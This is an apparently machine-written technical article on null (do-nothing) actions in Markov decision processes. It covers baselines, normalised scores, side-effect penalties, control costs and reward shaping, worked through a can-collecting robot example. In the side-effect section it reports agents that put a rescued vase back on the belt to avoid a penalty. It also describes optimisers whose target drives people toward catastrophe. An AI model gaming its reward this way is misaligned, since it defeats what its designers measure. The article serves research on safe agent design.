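# Doing nothing as the worst option: null actions and the modified Markov decision process

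## What "do nothing" means in a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for problems in which a program makes a series of decisions and collects numerical rewards. In many of these problems, one of the available choices is to do nothing, which researchers call the null action. A program that always takes the null action is a useful baseline, because any difference between its score and another program's score comes from what the other program did. Some uses of this comparison only work if never acting is the worst thing a program could do, but often it isn't. For example, a learner driver who leaves the car in the garage does better than one who crashes it. In such cases, someone has to change the problem before the comparison will work, and the changed problem is called a modified Markov decision process.

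### States, actions and value

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The program that picks the actions is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment.

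Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. At each step it can search for cans or stay where it is and wait for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

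Sutton and Barto leave the remaining quantities as symbols, so we will choose numbers for them. A successful period of searching brings in two cans, and a period of waiting one. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it low half the time. A search that starts on a low battery runs it flat half the time, in which case the robot gets no cans, receives the reward of −3 and starts again with a full battery.

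The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a can now is worth 1, a can one step later 0.9, and a can two steps later 0.81. *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection* (2012) describes the factor as controlling the contribution of distant rewards. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when a task never ends. Tasks that are sure to end don't need it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess programs that choose moves without searching ahead, sets γ = 1 and gives reward only for the result of the game.

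A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. Its value from a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects from there:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following the policy π.

The aim, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, is to find the policy for which this sum is largest.

For a robot that waits for ever, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. A policy that searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one takes slightly more work, because the value of each state depends on the value of the other:

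V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(high) + 0.5 × V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

The solution is V(high) ≈ 13.79 and V(low) ≈ 12.41. A problem with k actions in each of n states has k^n fixed rules to compare (*On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, 2013), a number that grows quickly as states are added. The robot has two choices on a high battery and three on a low one, so there are only six rules to compare here.

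| On a high battery | On a low battery | Value from high | Value from low |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | recharge | 13.79 | 12.41 |
| search | wait | 11.82 | 10.00 |
| wait | wait | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| wait | recharge | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| wait | search | 10.00 | 7.27 |
| search | search | 8.75 | 6.25 |

The robot that never stops searching comes last from either starting point. It does worse than the robot that never lifts a finger.

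### What counts as nothing

The usual symbol for the null action is ∅. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AI systems that change the world as little as possible, assumes that the set of actions includes a null action. The null policy takes ∅ in every state. For the robot, ∅ is "wait", and the null policy is the third row of the table.

Nothing in the mathematics identifies one action as the null one, though. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, a post on LessWrong, defines a reference agent that always outputs "what we can interpret as" a null action. Whoever sets up the problem decides which action that is, and the choice varies a good deal from task to task.

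In a video game, doing nothing usually means leaving the joystick at rest. The Farama Foundation's *Tennis*, a version of the old Atari game for training agents, has eighteen actions, and number 0 is NOOP, short for "no operation". In Go, doing nothing means passing. For a trader, it might mean holding the current position. In the Farama Foundation's *Acrobot*, where a motor at one joint has to swing a two-part pendulum upwards, it means applying zero torque. In the Mountain Car task of EnvPool's *Classic Control*, the agent may "cease any acceleration". For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string.

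Several of these are debatable. A robot arm at zero torque drops under its own weight, while an arm that holds its position needs its motors running, and either could count as doing nothing. A trader who holds a thousand shares and one who holds none are both doing nothing if they don't trade, but their returns over a year will be very different. The problem statement should specify what counts as doing nothing, because that choice determines the null policy's value.

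The environment keeps changing when the agent takes the null action ∅, which has its own transition probabilities like any other action. The opponent in Go plays on after a pass, and prices move while the trader holds. In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, action 0 is "do nothing", and a lander that takes it keeps falling towards the surface, where a crash brings a 100-point penalty. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car that is about to enter a curve and will leave the road if it does nothing. Tennis is a rare exception, because no point begins until the agent serves, so an agent that only takes NOOP never scores.

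Other tasks have no null action. Every action in the Farama Foundation's *Chess* moves a piece, since chess doesn't allow passing. Defining a null policy for such a task requires first adding a null action and deciding what it does.

### Gain and the normalised score

The null policy has value V^∅(s) in each state s. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest that any policy can obtain from s, and the minimal value V_min(s) is the lowest. Finding V_min is no harder in principle than finding V*, because it is the same problem with the sign of every reward reversed. For the robot on a high battery, V_min is 8.75, V^∅ is 10 and V* is 13.79.

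The gain of a policy π is V^π(s) − V^∅(s), the amount by which it beats doing nothing. Searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low has a gain of 3.79 from a high battery, while searching all the time has a gain of −1.25.

Gains come in whatever units the rewards do, which makes it hard to compare them across tasks. Dividing by the largest possible gain removes the units:

normalised score = (V^π(s) − V^∅(s)) / (V*(s) − V^∅(s))

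The null policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. The robot that always searches scores about −0.33. If doing nothing is already optimal, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. If doing nothing is nearly optimal, small differences between policies produce very large differences in score.

Benchmark scores often take this form, with different choices for the two ends. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored AI agents that do machine learning research on their own, using past data-science competitions. They set a do-nothing submission at 0 and the threshold for a gold medal at 100. Their agents averaged 93.2 with the strongest of three language models and the simplest form of memory. An agent can in principle score above 100, because the gold-medal threshold is not the best possible result.

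Games researchers more often put a random player at zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses the common "human-normalised" score for Atari games, in which a random policy gets 0 and a human expert gets 1. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced those games as a test bed, has a more careful variant, a scale that runs from the lowest to the highest score of 37 simple baseline agents. These include, for each action, an agent that only repeats it. The bottom of the scale is therefore no higher than the score of any constant-action policy in the set, though it can still be higher than V_min, the minimum over all policies.

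### When the gain can be negative

The gain from a state s is non-negative for every policy exactly when the null policy has minimal value there, that is, when V^∅(s) = V_min(s). If the two are equal, every policy has a value of at least V^∅(s), so no gain is negative. If they differ, V^∅(s) must be higher, because the null policy is itself a policy, and any policy that attains V_min(s) then has a negative gain. When the null policy has minimal value and V* is above V^∅, every normalised score lies between 0 and 1.

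Some tasks have this property from the start. Sutton and Barto mention a robot in a maze that gets a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes. A robot that never moves never escapes, so with γ = 0.9 its discounted return is −10. No policy can do worse, because −1 is the lowest possible reward at any step.

The can-collecting robot's task does not have it, and neither do many tasks with more at stake. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, report on a competition in which agents rerouted electricity through a small simulated grid to keep its lines from overloading. One of their baselines was a do-nothing agent, which left the grid in its standard layout. They write that this was "much better actually than taking random, and mostly stupid, actions". They then rescored two of the entries on a scale where the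 do-nothing agent got 0 and a planner that knew each scenario in advance got 100. One entry scored between 47 and 93 across the ten test scenarios. The other, built on expert rules, switched things back and forth erratically whenever the grid was loaded, and in one scenario it scored −10.5, which is worse than doing nothing.

Not every grid study looks like this. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) compared several agents on two small grids, with and without an opponent, and the do-nothing agent came last every time. All the other agents were trying to keep the grid running, so this result doesn't show that V^∅ = V_min. V_min is the minimum over all policies, including those that would bring the grid down as fast as possible, which such comparisons leave out.

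In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward cannot fix a negative gain, because it raises the value of every policy, including the null policy, by c/(1 − γ). Multiplying every reward by a positive number scales the gains but doesn't change their signs. Any change that makes V^∅ the lowest value must therefore treat the null policy differently from the other policies.

Good policies use the null action too. One of the two winning agents in the 2019 grid competition did nothing as long as every line was below 80% of its limit, and acted only above that. All the later solutions also used a threshold of this kind, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field. Waiting in this way is part of a plan, whereas abstaining means staying out of the task altogether, as the null policy does. Some models include abstaining as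 an action. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), the do-nothing action brings zero reward from then on, which amounts to stopping for good.

A penalty of 1,000 on every "wait" would make abstaining the can robot's worst option. It would also sharply lower the value of the policy that searches when the battery is high and waits when it is low, which is otherwise the second best of the six. The problem, then, is to change an MDP so that V^∅ = V_min while preserving what the task was meant to measure or teach.

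## Why a policy that never acts is used as the reference

Many researchers compare agents with inaction, but few need inaction to be the worst policy, and for some the comparison would become useless if it were. So it helps to see how existing work uses the null policy before changing an MDP to give that policy the lowest value.

Some of the null policy's advantages are practical. It requires no skill or training, so nobody has to check whether the reference policy is good enough. It is also the same for every agent, which gives different laboratories a common baseline. If each laboratory reports only a gain over its own previous model, readers can't compare the results.

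Inaction can also represent the world without the agent, but how well it does so depends on the null action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that taking such an action differs from never having deployed the agent, because the agent's presence can influence the environment. For example, people have to walk around a delivery robot that stands still on a narrow pavement.

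### The best, worst and random policies as references

The can-collecting robot shows how much the choice of reference matters. The policy that searches when the battery is high and waits when it is low is worth 11.82 starting from a high battery. The random policy below chooses each available action with equal probability.

| Reference policy | Value from a high battery | Lead of the search-and-wait policy |
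|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 13.79 | −1.97 |
| Random | 11.13 | 0.69 |
| Null (always wait) | 10.00 | 1.82 |
| Worst | 8.75 | 3.07 |

Reinforcement learning theorists mostly use the optimal policy as the reference and call the shortfall from it regret. Regret measures how much room for improvement remains, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that it cannot separate a helpful agent from a harmful one. For the robot, the threshold between the two is a regret of 3.79, and calculating it requires the value of waiting. The optimal policy is also the hardest reference to obtain, because finding it means solving the task.

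Comparing agents with the worst policy conveniently gives every agent a non-negative score, but a high score may only mean that the agent avoided sabotage. A robot policy worth 9.5 would comfortably beat the worst policy and still do less good than a robot that never acts. Some benchmark designers set zero even lower, at the lowest return the scoring rules allow, whether or not any policy can reach it.

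Random play is easy to produce and its value is easy to estimate, but how it compares with doing nothing varies from task to task. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. An agent that pressed buttons at random there would hardly affect the world, so its value would be slightly below that of no agent. In an environment where random actions break things, the value of random play could be very low. For the robot, the random policy is worth more than waiting when the battery is high, but less when it is low (9.41 against 10). The random policy also depends on how the programmer lists the actions. If two buttons both meant "search", it would search more often, but the null policy would not change.

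### Measuring optimisation against a reference agent

Some researchers want to measure how strongly an agent steers the world, whatever its task. They say an agent optimises when it reliably moves the world towards states that rank higher in some order of preference. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* uses the reference agent as a "measuring stick" for optimisation. Its method draws on work by Alex Altair.

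Running the null agent from the usual starting point gives the probability of each state at each time step. To measure another agent's optimisation, we take the state it reached and add up the null agent's probabilities for all states at least as good. If the sum is p, the other agent's optimisation is −log₂ p bits. For example, if inaction would have led to a state this good or better one time in eight, the agent's optimisation is 3 bits.

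This scale never goes below zero, because p is at most 1. The null agent still averages above zero because its outcomes are sometimes lucky. When they vary continuously, its average is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. An agent that reliably makes things worse scores less than that. If inaction never leads to a state as good as the one reached, p is zero and the number of bits is infinite, so the measure breaks down. In the Atari game Tennis, an agent that only takes NOOP never wins a point, so winning a single point would be enough to make the measure infinite.

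According to the post, an order of preference is of limited use alone because it doesn't determine whether getting the second-best state for certain is better than a coin flip between the best and the third best. Converting ranks into bits does determine this, but adding up the bits over time turns the method into ordinary reward maximisation, with the null agent's probabilities built into the reward.

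*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an optimiser by its target and an adjustable power k. At k = 0 the optimiser leaves the probabilities of the world's states unchanged, and the expected value of its target never falls as k rises. By definition, then, zero power gives the lowest expected value for the optimiser's own target, though it need not be the worst setting for anyone else.

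In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, which gives four configurations. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The agent has the same values except that it gives the crash a 1. Suppose all four are equally likely at first, and the agent's power k multiplies each one's probability by e^(k × the agent's value for it), with the results rescaled to sum to 1. At k = 0, the expected value is 0.75 for the agent and 0.5 for people. At k = 10, it is 0.96 for the agent and 0.26 for people. As k grows without limit, the probability of a crash approaches 1. Cross and colleagues call a target catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it drives human value to its lowest possible level. They define milder grades of catastrophe by a fixed threshold, and neither definition involves inaction.

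### Penalties for side effects

A robot that has to cross a room quickly may knock over a vase on the way, if nobody thought to put the vase in its reward function. Research on side effects tries to prevent this without listing every vase. In the scheme that Krakovna and colleagues set out in 2018, the agent receives at each step

r(s, a) − β × d(new state; baseline state),

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the new state deviates from a baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, counts how much harder it has become to reach other states than it would be from the baseline:

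d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s′ is the baseline state, and R(s; x) is close to 1 if the agent can reach x from s quickly and 0 if it can't reach x at all. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so d is larger. If the world matches the baseline, d is zero.

The obvious choice of baseline, the agent's starting state, goes wrong when the world changes by itself. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten it, the starting state can never be reached again, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

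The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had followed the null policy from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen. The baseline works badly when the agent's job is to prevent something. Suppose the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and brings a penalty at every later step. With a penalty of 0.2 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 2. The agent can avoid most of this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, and agents in the experiments did so.

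The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, and has no reason to undo its own work. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent places it on a belt, the designer also has to simulate what would follow from both states if the agent did nothing.

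This repair has its own gap, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a door. The agent has to go to a shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, inaction leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper returns to a baseline of inaction from the start, and replaces the penalty with an auxiliary reward for keeping future tasks achievable. It proves that in deterministic environments, if the task reward is zero, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. This puts inaction at the top of the auxiliary scale, whereas a non-negative scale of gain needs it at the bottom. The choice is deliberate, because an agent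 with no task should have no reason to interfere.

Lindner and colleagues dispute the assumption, common to all of these schemes, that inaction is a reasonable baseline. A cleaning robot that does nothing is harmless, but a car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares the driver's action at every moment of the journey with doing nothing at that moment. Inaction from the start is no better a baseline if the agent takes over a moving car. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

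Krakovna and colleagues give a partial answer in their 2020 paper, where they write that the baseline represents what happens by default and does not have to be safe. If the default outcome is bad, the agent didn't cause it, so it isn't a side effect. This reasoning works for assigning responsibility, but it works less well once the baseline enters the reward. If doing nothing leads to a crash, the reward penalizes the agent for avoiding the crash, and the task reward has to be large enough to outweigh that penalty.

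Lindner and colleagues raise the further problem that in chaotic environments, any action leads to a very different future from inaction. A heavy penalty on these differences stops the agent from acting, while a light one allows real damage as well as harmless differences. The problem is worse for more capable agents because they can foresee more of the differences.

### Costs for acting

Control theorists have used inaction in another way, as the behaviour that costs nothing. In the mid-2000s Emanuel Todorov introduced a class of problems called linearly solvable MDPs, in which the agent chooses the probabilities of the next states directly. The environment has passive dynamics p(s′|s), which are the probabilities if the agent leaves it alone. An agent that replaces them with u(s′|s) pays a cost q(s) for being in the state, plus

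KL(u‖p) = Σ u(s′|s) ln[ u(s′|s) / p(s′|s) ],

which is zero if u and p are the same and grows as they move apart. Write v(s) for the lowest expected total cost from s, and z(s) for e^(−v(s)). Choosing the best u then leads to

z(s) = e^(−q(s)) × Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

This equation is linear in z, hence the name, and solving it requires no search over actions. The optimal probabilities are proportional to p(s′|s) z(s′), so the agent starts from the probabilities that would apply if it did nothing and shifts them towards states with a lower cost-to-go.

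Suppose a single step has two outcomes, equally likely under the passive dynamics, with costs of 0 and 2. Doing nothing costs 1 on average. The agent does best by raising the probability of the good outcome to 0.88, for a total cost of 0.57. Making the good outcome certain costs ln 2, about 0.69, so complete control is worse than partial control. Forcing the bad outcome would cost 2.69. Inaction therefore has the lowest possible control cost, but its total cost lies between the best and the worst. The agent also can't bring about an outcome that has zero probability under the passive dynamics, because the control cost would be infinite.

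Developers of language models use the same KL term to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), researchers gave the model an option to abandon an answer halfway. The earlier model never did this, so the divergence was undefined for that option, and they had to leave it out of the calculation.

Impulse control deals with problems in which every intervention has a cost of its own, such as a broker's fee or the wear on a machine. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, brought it into reinforcement learning. Every action other than the null action has a strictly positive cost c(s, a). Their method trains two policies, of which one proposes an action and the other decides whether to let it through. The value of a state is the larger of two quantities:

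- the value of the best action now, minus its cost, with good decisions afterwards;
- R(s, ∅) + γ Σ P(s′|s, ∅) v(s′), the value of letting this step pass, again with good decisions afterwards.

This splits the states into a region where the agent acts and a region where it does nothing. Suppose the can robot loses 0.4 in reward for every search and every recharge. The previously best policy, searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one, never waits, so it loses 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 and its value drops to 9.79, below the 10 from waiting for ever. The best policy is now to search on a high battery, for a value of 11.09, and wait on a low one, where recharging would give −0.4 + 0.9 × 11.09 = 9.58 and waiting gives 10.

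Mguni and colleagues prove that repeating this comparison converges to the optimal values. Their proof doesn't assume that the null policy is the worst, and in their setting it usually isn't, because an agent that acts at every step without good reason can incur arbitrarily large costs.

### Useless actions and hospital records

A less expected use is in privacy law. American health privacy rules let hospital staff use a patient's records only for certain purposes, such as treatment. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing look for a way to tell from an access log whether an action could have served an allowed purpose. They express the purpose as a reward function, so an action was for treatment if it belongs to an optimal plan for an MDP that rewards good treatment.

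Checking only whether an action belongs to an optimal plan misses some violations. In one example, a physician takes an X-ray and can then forward the patient's record to a private practice he owns. Diagnosis brings a reward of 12. If the X-ray already shows the problem, sending the record first only delays the diagnosis. With γ = 0.9, this delay reduces the discounted reward from 10.8 to 9.72, so sending the record is not optimal and the auditor can call it a violation. But if the physician sends the record after the case is closed, doing so doesn't reduce the reward, and an optimal plan may include it.

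The null action closes this loophole. Taking it means stopping for good with no further reward, so every state has a null value of 0. An action is called useless in a state if no plan that begins with it is worth more than 0. Replacing a useless action with the null action never lowers a plan's value, and between two equally good plans the auditor keeps the one that does less. The audit first compares the value of each logged action with the value of stopping.

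In this model, the physician can always stop by taking the null action, so the value of the best policy, V*, is at least 0 in every state. Other policies can still be worth less than 0 if some actions have negative rewards.

### Baseline, worst-case and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues make the most elaborate recent use of a do-nothing reference in trying to define catastrophe. An agent that knocks over a vase is worse than no agent, but no one would call that a catastrophe, so they need a measure of how bad outcomes are as well as a point below which outcomes are bad.

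The reference point is the world without the agent. The modified MDP represents this world with an extra transition matrix, P_∅, rather than a null action. P_∅ gives the probabilities of the next states if nobody deploys the agent. People are still in this world and keep improving it. The baseline value, V^∅, is the expected return in this world, averaged over everything the designer is unsure about, including how to write down her own preferences as a reward function.

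One candidate for the bottom of the scale was the worst-case value V⁻, the expected return of an agent that knows the designer's preferences and does its best to frustrate them. It was rejected because the usual worry about advanced AI is indifference, not malice. People who cut down a rainforest harm its animals without wanting to, but the animals would be even worse off if people set out to torture them.

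They use what they call the orthogonal value V^⊥ instead. It is the expected return of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and otherwise as simple as possible, in the sense that the shortest computer program describes its probabilities. One such sequence might pick a state at random at every step. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

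V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅.

At η = 1, the agent has destroyed all the extra value that the present world, including its expected improvement, has over an arbitrary one, and at η = 0.5 it has destroyed half. The definition makes sense only if V^∅ is higher than V^⊥.

They calculate both values for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges wrap around. One square is the best place to be and another is the worst. With d⁺ and d⁻ for the distances to these two squares, the reward is

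r(s) = e^(−(d⁺)²/50) − e^(−(d⁻)²/50),

so it is close to 1 near the best square, close to −1 near the worst, and close to 0 far from both. The designer can't say in advance where either square is, and all positions are equally likely. The state starts fairly near the best square, because people have been working towards it. With no agent, it moves one square closer with probability 0.8 at each step. The discount factor is 0.9, so no return can exceed 10.

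In this world the baseline value is about 7.8. Staying at the starting point forever would account for 4.1 of that, and further human progress adds the other 3.7. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a path chosen without knowledge of the two squares is as likely to pass near one as near the other. An agent is 0.5-catastrophic if its expected return is 3.9 or less.

The zero comes from the example's symmetry, and the paper acknowledges that the distributions were chosen somewhat arbitrarily. It also mentions contrived cases in which V^∅ falls below V^⊥, for instance if people tend to make things worse. The definition doesn't require that any agent could produce the orthogonal sequence. In the grid, an agent moves one square at a time, while a sequence with a new random square at each step can move between distant squares.

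The case for calling the drop catastrophic rests on an informal argument about Minecraft. The designer has spent a long time building a city. A program for choosing blocks at random takes 12 symbols of Python, by the authors' count. It is hard to see how 12 symbols could describe either a city she would like or one she would hate, which in their example is a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. So the orthogonal value should be far below the baseline and far above the worst case. This is plausible for ordinary programming languages, though the authors concede that someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description.

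On this scale, only values below V^∅ are of interest. If someone modified the MDP so that V^∅ = V_min, no agent could do worse than the baseline, so the definition would have nothing to measure.

### Which results need inaction to be the floor

Side-effect researchers need inaction to be acceptable, so they give it a penalty of zero and penalize the agent for anything it disturbs. *Knowing When to Quit* goes further by giving a language model a fixed reward between 0 and 1 for giving up on an answer. This reward represents the value of refusing or passing the question to someone else, and raising it makes the model give up more often. If abstaining earned less than any wrong answer, the model would have no reason to abstain.

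Treating gain as a non-negative quantity, with zero meaning no gain, requires doing nothing to be the worst option. Regret and differences between policies make sense whatever their sign, so neither depends on where inaction ranks.

A normalised score can be read as a probability only if it isn't negative. A policy that scores 0.4 is worth exactly as much as a lottery that runs the optimal policy with probability 0.4 and the null policy otherwise. The robot that always searches scores −0.33, which can't be a probability. Ratios have a similar problem, since "twice the gain" means little if one of the gains is negative. A guarantee that a method achieves at least half the optimal gain is informative only if the lowest possible gain is zero. Logarithms are undefined for negative gains, and so in general are geometric means, which people use to average scores over many tasks.

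A null policy with the lowest possible value can serve as the zero of a scale and still be useless as a starting point for learning. One example involves success conditioning, a training method in which a policy learns from its own successful attempts. The convergence analysis in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes that the starting policy has a positive value in every state except the absorbing one, where the task ends. If any other state has zero value, the analysis removes it and sends every transition into it to the absorbing state. The assumption then holds, but the agent can no longer learn anything in the removed states. If the starting policy were a null policy worth zero everywhere, this repair would remove the entire task.

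Game players have changed scoring rules before to discourage passivity. *Beyond Search-Imitation* mentions chess tournaments that gave three points for a win and one for a draw, which reduces the value of a draw from half a win to a third. A draw is still better than a loss under this rule. *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposes a stricter rule for testing programs on games. If 1,000 moves pass without a result, the program receives a draw, but the game continues. After another 1,000 moves, it receives a loss. This makes stalling a poor strategy, but losing on purpose is still worse, because a program that stalls at least receives the draw first.

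Neither rule makes the null policy the worst one, and that is not the aim of either source. The general construction, with chess as its main case, does not seem to have been published, so we derive it here from the standard definitions of policy and value.

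## How to build a process in which abstaining is worst

"Doing nothing is the worst option" can mean three different things, and some of them require much larger changes to a task than others.

### Three meanings of "worst"

- Abstaining is worst from the start if V^∅(s₀) = V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the state in which the task begins.
- Abstaining is worst from every state if V^∅(s) = V_min(s) for every s.
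- The null action is worst at every step if taking it even once is never better than taking any other action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.

Abstaining can be worst from the start without being worst from every state. Suppose a decorator gets 10 for accepting a job. Once she has accepted, she can leave the walls alone and get nothing more, or ruin them and pay 5 in damages. Abstaining from the start is worst because it earns her 0, while accepting the job leaves her with 10 or 5. But after she has accepted, leaving the walls alone is worth 0 and ruining them is worth −5, so abstaining is better.

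Doing nothing can also be worst from every state without being worst at every step. Suppose a gardener has a single pear, which is half ripe today (state s) and will be ripe tomorrow (state s′). If he picks it today (action a), the episode ends with a reward of 0.5. If he does nothing, he gets 0 and moves on to s′. There he can pick the ripe pear (action b) for a reward of 1, which ends the episode. If he does nothing again, the pear rots and the episode ends with a reward of 0. There is no discounting.

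Never picking the pear has value 0 from either state, and no policy has a lower value, so always abstaining is worst from every state. But the best policy from s is to do nothing once and then pick, which has value 1, while picking immediately has value 0.5. A null action can therefore be the best first move even when always taking it is the worst policy.

A benchmark that starts every run in the same state and reports one score per run only needs abstaining to be worst from that state. Anyone who measures gains partway through a task, or starts runs from many states, needs abstaining to be worst from every state. The constructions below aim for this stronger condition. A non-negative gain never requires the null action to be worst at every step. That requirement would be unsuitable for a power grid controller, whose best plan may be to leave the grid alone until a line gets close to its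 limit.

### A test that looks one step ahead

Comparing the null policy with every other policy is hopeless in a large task, but there is a shortcut. Write

Q^∅(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V^∅(s′)

for the value of taking action a once and then doing nothing for ever, where r(s, a) is the expected reward of a in s. With γ below 1, abstaining is worst from every state exactly when Q^∅(s, a) ≥ V^∅(s) for every state and every action.

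To see that passing the test is enough, suppose an agent starts in state s, follows any policy π for one step, and then does nothing for ever. By the test, this is worth at least V^∅(s). If the agent follows π for a second step before stopping, the test implies that the extra step can't lower the value from the state where it is taken. The same holds for every further step. Because of discounting, the value of following π for n steps and then doing nothing approaches V^π(s) as n grows, so V^π(s) ≥ V^∅(s).

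Conversely, if some action a fails the test in some state s, then the policy that takes a in s and ∅ everywhere else has a lower value from s than the null policy. This is policy improvement in reverse. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that changing the action in one state can strictly improve a policy, and describes a "lazy" algorithm that changes the action in only one state each round.

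The can-collecting robot needs three checks. Waiting forever is worth 10 from either battery level. On a high battery, searching once and then waiting is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which passes because it is more than 10. On a low battery, recharging once and then waiting is worth 0 + 9 = 9. Searching once on a low battery earns a reward of 2 or −3 with equal probability, an average of −0.5, so searching and then waiting is worth −0.5 + 9 = 8.5. Both low-battery checks fail because the values are below 10. The high-battery state passes even though V_min, the lowest value achievable from there, is 8.75, because the robot can run its battery down and then choose actions that are worse than waiting. So every state has to pass before we can conclude that waiting is worst in any of them.

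The test also shows that if the null action is worst at every step, then abstaining is worst from every state. This is because the definition covers every way of continuing afterwards, including doing nothing forever.

### Changes to the reward that cannot help

We have already seen that multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any gain. A cleverer idea is to pay the agent for leaving the states where inaction would keep it. The best-known way to do this is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

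γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping is meant to speed up learning. As Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, the agent trains on the shaped process, but the original one remains the standard for evaluation. Our purpose is nearly the reverse, since we want to change how the null policy compares with the others. Shaping can't do that, because most of the extra rewards cancel. Over three steps they add up to

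[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Over T steps the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's value from s therefore falls by Φ(s), so the difference in value between any two policies doesn't change.

Suppose we give the robot's high-battery state a potential of 5 and its low-battery state a potential of 0. Waiting on a high battery now earns a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5 instead of 1. The value of waiting forever falls from 10 to 5, but the value of always searching also falls by 5, from 8.75 to 3.75. The apparent penalty for idleness therefore leaves searching's gain over waiting at −1.25.

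Changing the potential during training doesn't avoid this. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that if the designer uses the current potential when the agent leaves a state and the updated one when it arrives, the sum still reduces, this time to minus the first potential of the first state.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare shaping with a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed to get from one place to another doesn't depend on the route. They also prove the converse, that an added reward must be potential-based shaping if it comes to the same total along every infinite path from a given state.

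*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem of Skalse and Abate about which reward changes preserve the order of policies. If the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor are fixed, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if we can turn one into the other by combining three operations: multiplying by a positive number, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. An example of the third operation is giving the robot a reward of 3 for a search that leaves its battery high and 1 for a search that leaves it low, instead of 2 for each.

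So if abstaining isn't already the worst option, a designer who wants to make it worst by changing only the rewards needs a change that isn't on this list.

### Why a constant matters when episodes vary in length

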